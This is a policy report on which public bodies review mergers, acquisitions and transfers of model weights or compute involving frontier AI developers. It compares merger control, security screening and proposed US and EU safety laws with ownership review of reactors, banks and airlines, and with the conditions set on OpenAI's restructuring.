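# Safety regulators, competition authorities and changes of control over frontier AI

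## Who reviews a change of control over frontier AI today

When one company buys another, a competition authority (a public body that enforces competition law) may examine how the sale affects rivalry between firms. If the company for sale is a frontier developer, one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, a safety regulator could also ask for a say. A safety regulator here is a public body whose task is to prevent serious harm from frontier AI, whether it is an agency, an institute or an office inside a ministry. It would want to know whether the new owner can keep dangerous models secure and will use them with care. The law has to settle which body decides what, and it has barely begun to do so for AI.

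### What can change hands

A change of control is a transaction after which a different person can decide how a developer, a trained model or a computing cluster is used. The most familiar case is the sale of a whole company, in which the new owner acquires the shares and, with them, the company's models, contracts and computers. The staff may or may not stay. The buyer, seller and closing date are known, so an authority knows whom to address and how long it has to act. If the sale turns out badly, a court or authority can order the buyer to sell the business again, although the company will usually have changed by then.

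Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing through a neural network and so determine its output. Because weights are a file, a developer can sell or license a copy and keep its own, without any change in its own ownership. If an authority later orders the buyer to delete its copy, it is hard to prove that no other copy exists. A transfer of weights may therefore be impossible to undo, and a review that begins afterwards may come too late.

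Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run models. A data centre stands in one place and draws a lot of power, so an authority can find it and order its sale. But companies often rent computing power instead of buying it, so a new contract can change who decides what runs on the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that month against a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Compute also comes without a model, so the danger a new controller poses depends on which models it already has or can train.

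### How merger control works

Merger control is the law under which competition authorities review mergers and acquisitions and can seek to stop or alter them. In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission share this work. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does it in the United Kingdom, and the European Commission handles the largest cases in the European Union. A large deal usually goes through several of these reviews at once, and each authority reaches its own decision.

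In the US and the EU, the parties must notify the authority of a transaction above a certain size, and they may not complete it until the authority clears it or the waiting period runs out. In the UK, a buyer may complete a deal without notifying the CMA, but the CMA can open an inquiry on its own initiative, normally within four months of the deal's completion or of its becoming public, whichever comes later. It can also order the two businesses to operate separately in the meantime.

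Officials then hold a short first inquiry to separate the harmless deals, which are the majority, from the rest. If doubts remain, the authority opens an in-depth inquiry. It demands internal documents, questions customers and rivals, and tries to work out what the market would look like with and without the merger. In the US, this stage begins with a "second request" for documents and data. The parties often need months to answer it, so a US review often takes longer than the time limit in the table below suggests.

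| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Compulsory above the threshold | Voluntary | Compulsory above the threshold |
| Main thresholds | Deal worth more than about $134 million (2026 figure); up to about $536 million, the parties must also meet a size test | Since January 2025: target's UK turnover above £100 million; or a combined 25% share of supply that the merger increases, with one party's UK turnover above £10 million; or one party with a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other with a link to the UK | Combined world turnover above €5 billion, and at least two parties with more than €250 million each in the EU; a lower set of figures applies to deals that span at least three member states |
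| First inquiry | 30 days for most deals | 40 working days | 25 working days, or 35 if the parties offer remedies |
| In-depth inquiry | Ends 30 days after the parties comply with the second request, unless they agree to wait longer | 24 weeks, plus up to 8 | 90 working days, up to 125 with extensions |
| Legal test | Whether the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly" | Substantial lessening of competition | Significant impediment to effective competition |
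| Who can prohibit | A court, at the agency's request; the Federal Trade Commission can also use its own administrative procedure | The CMA | The Commission |

The American threshold depends mainly on the price of the deal, while the European one depends mainly on the companies' sales. A deal for a young AI laboratory with a high valuation and few customers can therefore meet the American threshold but not the European one.

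The authorities also differ in how much control a buyer must gain before they can act. UK law sets the lowest threshold, "material influence", which is the ability to influence a company's policy without directing it. Even so, several partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies have stayed outside merger control.

The authority's final assessment is of how the transaction would affect rivalry and, through it, prices, quality, innovation and access. If it finds harm, it can allow the deal on a condition, called a remedy, such as the sale of a division or a duty to supply rivals. Otherwise, it prohibits the deal or goes to court to stop it. None of the three legal tests mentions accidents, misuse or the theft of model weights, so an official who thinks a buyer is careless with dangerous models has no ground under them to oppose the deal unless the carelessness also weakens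 competition.

### National-security screening

Governments separately screen acquisitions for security risks. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, reviews purchases by foreign buyers, and the president can block them. British ministers have wider powers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. They can also review domestic buyers and call in sales of assets, including valuable information such as model weights. Larger share purchases in certain sectors, including AI, need their approval in advance. In the EU, member states make the final decision. When security and competition decisions conflict, the security decision generally prevails. This screening is the closest existing equivalent to a safety review of ownership, but it focuses on hostile or untrustworthy buyers. CFIUS could not review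 one American company's purchase of another, even if the buyer had weak safety practices.

### What the AI safety bodies may order

The European AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of the existing safety bodies. Since August 2026 the Commission, working through the Office, can enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the model and its provider, so a new owner inherits the duties, but a takeover does not itself require a decision from the Office. A different department of the Commission reviews mergers under a separate law.

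In the United States, the binding rules so far come from the states. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, to which developers must disclose who owns them. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires an outside evaluation, whereas California only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. According to CSIS, the final New York text takes the same approach as California's.

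The states have not adopted stronger tools. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that provide compute, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to CSIS, no newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown requirement. The California and New York laws that did pass apply only to developers, so they do not cover a company that buys a data centre but trains nothing in it.

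The two best-known government testing bodies have even less formal power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, because it has no statutory power to demand a model or hold one back. Both bodies can warn a developer or minister that a model is dangerous, but they rely on others to act on the warning.

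### The federal position in the United States

Washington does more in practice than CAISI's lack of formal power suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The Trump administration, which had firmly opposed new AI rules, then began to consider government review before release. An executive order of 2 June made this review voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

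Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users to comply, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Later in June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, bases the claim in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* on one case of compulsion and one request that a developer chose to grant. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check how far the practice extends.

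The organisation argues that a president who controls releases could hold back one company's model and allow that of a competitor, perhaps one in which he or his family has invested. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a decision made in the name of safety can affect competition without involving a competition authority. The export controls that keep foreigners from accessing a model would presumably also prevent its sale to a foreign buyer, but they would not prevent a sale between two American companies.

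In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, the draft would establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check the safety frameworks of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day, and states could not regulate the development of models for three years. The Institute for Law & AI calls CAISI's role under the draft "quasi-regulatory", but CAISI would not approve models before release, and the summary lists no power over acquisitions.

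The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July. This version would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. It also adds a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Here too, the summary mentions no power over acquisitions.

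A transaction could nevertheless matter under the bill because of how it defines its terms. In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending "together with its affiliates", so a modest laboratory that joins a very large group could move up a tier and have to submit to continuing outside assessment. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Selling a copy of the weights therefore looks like a deployment, which the Secretary could suspend if the risk were imminent. Buying the whole company does not look like one, since the model stays where it was. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or started to, so the duties on developers might not reach a firm that buys finished weights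 and only runs them. Developers must report theft of weights as a critical safety incident, but an authorised sale does not meet that definition.

More proposals followed in the autumn, and most were stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

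- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with backers from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities may grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

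Other members of Congress would give the job to other departments. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review models for 30 days before release, with one possible 30-day extension. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for noncompliance, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. If Congress passed several of these bills, a developer would have more than one safety regulator, not counting any competition authority.

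Staffing is a difficulty for any of these reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that requires CAISI to evaluate each model before release but doesn't let it block the release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The institute points out that this check is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. The American AI Security Act also permits release if the government fails to finish in time. An acquisition review with a deadline would have the same weakness.

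Only one of the recent proposals covers ownership in any detail. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she released in October as a framework and has not introduced as a bill, borrows from the licensing of national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and the framework would ban cross-shareholdings and interlocking executive boards. The framework also includes safety testing. It leaves open which firms would count as AI companies and how the ownership limits would work for businesses organised in different ways.

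In the meantime the administration relies on promises. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about internal and external safety audits. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 3 December administration officials met the companies and agreed on the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aims to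 hold a meeting of an independent board committee. None of the published milestones concerns a sale of the company or its weights.

A statute may have a better chance in the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That is fewer than the 60 votes most bills need there and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

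### Who may refuse an acquisition

Under the powers described above, no AI safety body can approve or refuse an acquisition. The European AI Office can restrict the buyer's models after the purchase, New York's office can learn who the owners are, and CAISI and its British counterpart can give advice if asked. Competition authorities, security screeners and the courts can stop the transaction itself. There are four views on whether this division of powers should change.

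- Competition authorities should go on reviewing changes of control, while the safety regulator supervises whoever ends up in charge of the models.
- The safety regulator should hold a safety-only review of its own, which may consider safety and security but not competitive effects.
- The safety regulator should judge competition too, under a public-interest test, meaning a legal test that lets it weigh several aims in one decision.
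- One authority should take the final decision, after formal advice from the others on the matters they know best.

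## The case for leaving the review to competition authorities

Lawmakers could leave the approval of sales as it is and rely on the safety regulator to supervise whoever develops or runs the models, before and after a sale. Supporters of this approach can accept that owners matter for safety; they argue only that a regulator with proper powers over a company gains little from a power over its sale.

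1. Safety law places duties on whoever develops or runs a dangerous model, such as testing it, guarding its weights and reporting incidents.
2. These duties stay in force when the business changes hands, so the new owner takes them on.
3. If the new owner breaches them, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or restrict its models.
4. A second approval would therefore make the parties wait without protecting anyone further.

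A developer can also become careless under the same owner, for example by dismissing its safety team. A regulator that relied on approving sales would miss this, whereas ongoing duties apply whether or not the developer is sold. The regulator also has better evidence after a sale, when it can inspect what the buyer does rather than judge the buyer by its record and promises.

### Duties that attach to the company

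Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the most developed account of such duties in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, though they were not discussing acquisitions. They argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of picking out particular models or uses. California's S.B. 1047 would have picked out models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A company may also create dangers that do not come from any model, by guarding a valuable algorithm badly, failing to vet its staff, or quietly abolishing an internal safeguard.

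Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. This reasoning supports supervising AI companies continuously and treating a sale as one of many events that might lower standards. But it does not rule out a power to approve sales, since American bank regulators supervise banks continuously and also vet prospective buyers. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to oversight as close as that of nuclear plants.

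The sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, but it is enough to work out how the statute would apply to a transaction. In an ordinary takeover, the laboratory keeps spending, so the statute still covers it, whoever owns the shares. If two laboratories that each spend $600 million merge and keep up their research, the combined company exceeds the threshold and takes on duties that neither had before.

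A developer might instead split its research among several companies, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can look through a company to its owners, labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking law tests whether firms are under common control. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and expect any evasion among so few to be obvious. Similar tests could catch a developer that moves a model to a sister company, but the sample wording mentions only "an individual or entity", so legislators would need to add affiliates. New York has done this in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which includes affiliates' revenue in a developer's revenue and allows a "person" to be a group acting in concert.

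An unrelated buyer is harder to deal with. Suppose a company that spends $50 million a year on research pays $2 billion for a copy of a frontier model's weights. The sample statute counts spending on activity meant to develop or train advanced models, and the price of a finished model does not obviously qualify. If it does not, the buyer would control the model without any of the statute's duties. An owner who bought a whole laboratory, ended its research and only sold access to its models would also cease to be covered after a full calendar year without enough spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer.

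New York dropped a clause that partly addressed this problem. Under an earlier text from the New York State Senate, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on the duties. The clause was still in the bill that went to the governor, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. In 2026 the legislature replaced that article with one whose definitions contain no such clause. The new definition of a frontier developer, like the FRONTIER Act's, depends on training, so it appears to leave the same gap for a buyer that runs finished weights or adjusts them only a little. Even the old clause would not have covered a seller that kept a copy.

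Legislators could close this gap by placing the duties on anyone who holds a frontier model's weights. Until they do, the claim that a new owner takes on the duties holds when the owner buys the company, but is doubtful when it buys only the model.

### Whether inherited duties work in practice

An Australian case tested this claim. In February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, ordered Twitter to report on its measures against child sexual abuse material. Three weeks later Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp. and ceased to exist. X Corp. sent a report that left some questions unanswered, and argued in court that the order did not bind it. Justice Wheelahan rejected that argument in 2024. He held that under the law of Nevada, where X Corp. is incorporated, the surviving company took on Twitter's liabilities, "including the regulatory obligations", according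 to AAP's *X Corp loses court challenge over child abuse notice*. An appeal failed in 2025.

In May 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved an agreed penalty of A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026). The breach had lasted about five weeks, ending when X Corp. sent a supplementary response in May 2023. So the duty passed to the successor, and the regulator got further answers fairly soon, but a binding ruling and a penalty took three years.

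The result depended on a merger of two companies. Under American law, a company that buys only assets generally takes on only the liabilities it agrees to, so a buyer of model weights alone might have a better defence. The size of the penalty also matters. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is little to a company that can afford a frontier laboratory. The European Union's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be much harder to ignore. The case for supervision after the sale is therefore stronger in Europe than in New York.

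### What delay costs the seller

*M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) criticizes slow merger review in the United States. It was published by ACT, The App Association, a trade association for small technology companies. ACT describes its members as potential acquisition targets, so they have a direct interest in quick approvals. According to figures the paper cites from the law firm Dechert, the average significant merger investigation lasted 12.3 months in 2025, compared with 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. These investigations cover the difficult cases, which are a minority of all deals.

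ACT also reports that acquisitions account for more than 90% of start-up exits, in which founders and investors turn their shares into money. If acquisitions become slow or uncertain, it argues, investors will put less money into start-ups. Delay alone can end a deal. Verisk, a data company, abandoned its purchase of the software firm AccuLynx in December 2025 because the Federal Trade Commission had not finished its review by the deadline in the parties' agreement.

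A long review can harm the company being sold even if the deal is eventually approved. ACT cites the legal scholar Sam Weinstein, who argues that acquisition contracts restrict what the company may do during a review, and that the company weakens as the months pass. In AI, a leading product may fall behind within months, so a year under these restrictions could do great damage. A slow safety review could also reduce safety, because a laboratory that is losing researchers and running short of money may neglect its security.

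ACT directs all this at the competition authorities, however, and does not discuss safety approvals. Its evidence supports a faster competition review more strongly than it supports having no separate safety review. If the two reviews ran at the same time, the safety review would add delay only when it finished last. An approval requirement limited to frontier developers would affect very few start-ups, so the 90% figure has little bearing on it, unless the law also required approval whenever a frontier developer bought a small company.

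ACT's own remedy is to set statutory deadlines for merger review. A safety review could have deadlines too, if the regulator had enough staff to meet them.

### Approval as leverage

Delay also gives the reviewer bargaining power. The buyer's financing may expire and the seller's staff want to know whom they will work for, so the parties may accept a condition the regulator could never have imposed by an ordinary rule. ACT accuses the competition agencies of using such "procedural leverage", and telecoms companies have made similar complaints about merger conditions. A safety regulator might ask for a data centre in a minister's constituency, or for changes to what a chatbot tells users about politics. The risk of such demands is greater than in an industry with settled technical standards, because almost any demand about a powerful AI system can be presented as a safety measure.

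China's treatment of Manus, a Singapore-based start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, is an extreme example of pressure during a review. Meta completed its purchase of the company in late December 2025 for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Chinese officials then opened a foreign-investment security review. According to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026), they barred two co-founders from leaving China in March. In April they ordered the companies to reverse the deal. This was security screening, and it is weak evidence of how a safety regulator answerable to independent courts would behave.

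Competition authorities can be drawn into the same sort of bargaining. Freshfields' *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), written by lawyers who advise companies on mergers, describes merger control as increasingly "a forum through which governments seek to shape the ownership" of strategic technologies, and gives examples from the EU, the US and China. Leaving the review to competition authorities would therefore not remove political pressure from AI deals, but it would give governments one fewer opportunity to apply it.

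### What a later penalty cannot reverse

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the regulator can correct a bad owner in time. Some of the harm may happen during the handover. If a buyer copies the weights to a poorly protected system and someone steals them, the regulator can't undo the theft by fining the buyer.

Safety staff may leave, or the new owner may dismiss them. Twitter had 279 engineers working on trust and safety on the day before its acquisition in October 2022 and 55 on 31 May 2023, according to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). The figures show how fast a safety team can shrink, but they cannot prove that a change of owner generally has this effect, because they cover one social media company at a time when much of the technology industry was cutting jobs. eSafety, the Australian regulator, requested the figures in June 2023 and published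 them the following January, long after most of the engineers had gone and too late for a penalty to reassemble the team.

A new owner can also lawfully abandon the seller's commitments. New York's law punishes a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, but it lets the developer change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A buyer could therefore weaken the commitments and then comply with the weaker version. The regulator would learn of the change after it had taken effect.

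Manus also shows how hard it is to undo a completed deal. A government can separate two businesses, but their engineers keep what they learned while the businesses were combined. Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team by the time the order came, and Gordon (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that it was unclear how Meta could reverse the purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Meta cuts Manus off from its internal systems* reports that Meta began by locking Manus employees out of its internal data systems and barring its own staff from using Manus tools for work, while Manus's founders tried to raise about $1 billion to buy the company back.

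### Notice with emergency powers

One reply is to require the parties to notify the safety regulator before control passes, and to let it intervene only in an emergency. New York has a weak version of the notice requirement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model is transferred. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. The section does not require advance notice or give the state's office any power to stop the transfer, and the sale of a copy may not count as a transfer of ownership. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would provide something like the emergency power.

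A law that combined the two could deal with much of the harm at the handover. The regulator could delay a transfer of weights until it had inspected the buyer's security. It could not stop safety staff from resigning, but it could halt the most dangerous work until the company had replaced them. The law could preserve the seller's commitments without an emergency power, by binding the buyer to the seller's framework for a fixed period. This arrangement fits the general approach of *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which argues that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently later.

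A sale that needs only notice goes ahead after a short period if the regulator does nothing, whereas a sale that needs approval must wait until the regulator grants it. To block a sale under a notice rule, the regulator needs evidence of danger that would stand up in court. Harmless deals therefore lose little time, and officials have less bargaining power.

An emergency power would not stop many worrying buyers, because their purchases would not create an emergency. A company with mediocre security that plans to halve the developer's safety team may pose no imminent risk of catastrophe on the day of the sale, so it would get the weights. If legislators lowered the standard far enough to stop such a buyer, the emergency power would effectively become a power to approve or reject sales.

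## The case for a separate review limited to safety

A safety-only review could stop a buyer who is merely careless, which an emergency power would not do. A change of control over a frontier developer or its weights would need the safety regulator's approval. The regulator would decide whether the new controller is fit to hold and run the models, and could refuse the sale or attach conditions on those grounds alone.

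The main argument for a separate safety review is that it would take place before the sale closes, while the seller still holds the weights and employs the safety staff. If the regulator refuses permission, both stay with the seller. A buyer also has more reason to answer questions fully while it waits for permission.

### New York's disclosure rule

The lightest version of such a review is the disclosure rule in New York's RAISE Act (section 1428 of the state's General Business Law). Large developers must file a statement with the new office in the state's financial regulator and renew it every two years, and also whenever a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially.

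A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only holders of 50% or more. An investor could therefore own 40% of a publicly traded developer, enough to dominate most shareholder votes, without appearing in the statement.

The text from the New York State Senate forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This resembles a licence, but the section gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete and true statement. The penalty is $1,000 a day, which also applies if a developer doesn't correct false information. Over a year, that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large.

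The office could still make the statement more useful. It must contain whatever information the office requires, and the financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains. The office might ask how the new owner stores the weights, or how many safety staff have left. But it would probably get the answers after the sale, and it could not block the sale because of them.

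### How other industries approve new owners

Regulators of nuclear reactors, banks, insurers and airlines already review new owners, and they have more power than New York's office.

| | US reactors | EU and UK banks and insurers | US airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | European Central Bank for banks in the euro area; national supervisors for insurers and other banks | Department of Transportation |
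| What starts a review | Any direct or indirect transfer of control of the licence | A buyer reaching 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the shares or votes, or gaining significant influence with less | A substantial change in ownership, such as a new holder of 10% of the voting stock, or in management or operations |
| What the regulator examines | Technical and financial qualifications; foreign control | Reputation and finances of the buyer; reputation and experience of the new managers; whether the firm can still meet its rules; suspicion of money laundering | Competence of the managers; finances and plans; record of obeying the law; control by US citizens |
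| Time limit | None in the Atomic Energy Act | 60 working days, plus a pause for missing information, usually of up to 20 | None |
| If the regulator does not decide | The transfer may not go ahead | The purchase counts as approved | The share sale may close, and the airline keeps flying unless the department acts |

The nuclear rule is the strictest. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids the transfer of a licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Transfer of licenses*, the reactor regulation in the US government's online code (eCFR), covers transfers made "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control of the license", so buying the licence holder's parent company also needs consent.

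1. The parties apply before the sale closes and describe the buyer's identity and its technical and financial qualifications.
2. The NRC publishes the application, and people whom the transfer would affect can ask for a hearing.
3. NRC staff check whether the buyer has the expertise to run the plant and the money to run it and eventually dismantle it. They also look for foreign control, which the act generally forbids, although Congress relaxed the ban in 2024 for investors from some friendly countries.
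4. The NRC consents, with conditions if it sees a need for them, or refuses.

It does not examine competition at this stage, although it once did so when it licensed reactors.

How closely the NRC reviews safety depends on the kind of sale. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* distinguishes a direct transfer, in which the plant gets a new owner, from an indirect one, in which the licensee stays the same but its parent changes. Indirect transfers are more common. According to an older NRC account, technical expertise is generally not an issue in these cases. In a direct transfer, the depth of the review depends on how much the plant's staff and organisation will change.

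Much of the NRC's review of a licence transfer concerns money. When the NRC simplified its hearings on transfers in 1998, it said that a licensee's finances matter over the long term but have no "direct or immediate impact" on the requirements for daily operation. For daily safety it relies on licence conditions and inspectors, much as supporters of supervision after a sale would like an AI regulator to do. The nuclear example is therefore good evidence that a regulator can require consent to every change of control, but weaker evidence that requiring consent prevents accidents. An AI sale may carry more immediate risk than the sale of a reactor, because the model's weights may move to the buyer's computers within days, while a reactor stays where it is.

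A safety review with no deadline can still finish before another agency's review of the same deal. The power company Vistra applied in April 2023 for consent to take over Energy Harbor's reactors, and the NRC consented at the end of September. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which examined the deal's effect on electricity markets, approved it in February 2024.

An investor who plans to cross one of the thresholds must notify the bank or insurance supervisor and send the required documents. Once the file is complete, the supervisor has 60 working days to decide. It may oppose the purchase only if it has reasonable grounds under the criteria listed in the law, or if the buyer's information is incomplete. The UK kept essentially the same system when it left the EU. Its Prudential Regulation Authority decides on banks and insurers, and a buyer who goes ahead without notifying it commits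 a criminal offence.

EU law also forbids supervisors to examine an acquisition "in terms of the economic needs of the market", and the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires regulators to disregard those needs. A supervisor may not, for example, reject a buyer because it thinks the country has enough foreign banks. This rule is narrower than a ban on considering competition, but the list of grounds also omits competition, so the combined effect is close to the division of work that a safety-only review would need.

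American airlines must be "fit, willing, and able" to fly, and must remain so after they receive their certificate. If a new shareholder or management team changes the facts behind the last finding of fitness, the airline sends updated information to the Department of Transportation, which can suspend or revoke the certificate. Federal Aviation Administration inspectors separately check the aircraft, crews and maintenance. The department can therefore act against an unfit new owner without holding up every sale, though it may act only after the owner has taken over. Its review is not fully separate from competition policy, because it must also consider the effect on competition among airlines if the certificate itself passes to another company.

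### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have already set safety conditions on the reorganisation of OpenAI, a frontier developer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed ending that control. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October that year. She and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint its directors.

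Delaware Attorney General Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object to OpenAI's recapitalization. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the company's commitments. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI a day earlier contains similar safety terms and more detail about notice.

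- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must disregard the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require measures to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may observe its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
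- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. California receives a copy of the contract and of any material amendment.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company. The same applies if it wants to change the company's mission, weaken its own right to appoint directors or let either headquarters leave California.

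Delaware's list also requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. In California, the 21 days do not start until OpenAI files a complete notice. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the transaction, and the nonprofit pays the reasonable cost. A safety regulator short of staff could use both California rules.

The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto over a later sale. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself or its material assets, and an attorney general who disagreed with that approval would have to go to court. Jennings was ready to do so, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), and her office planned to check on the company every quarter.

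In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), campaigners who had opposed the original plan, including a former OpenAI employee, called the result a substantial improvement. But they pointed out that part of the committee's authority rests on an unpublished document from September 2024, and that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. A director who had approved a product for the company might then have to vote to stop it for the nonprofit. They also doubted that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the committee had its own staff.

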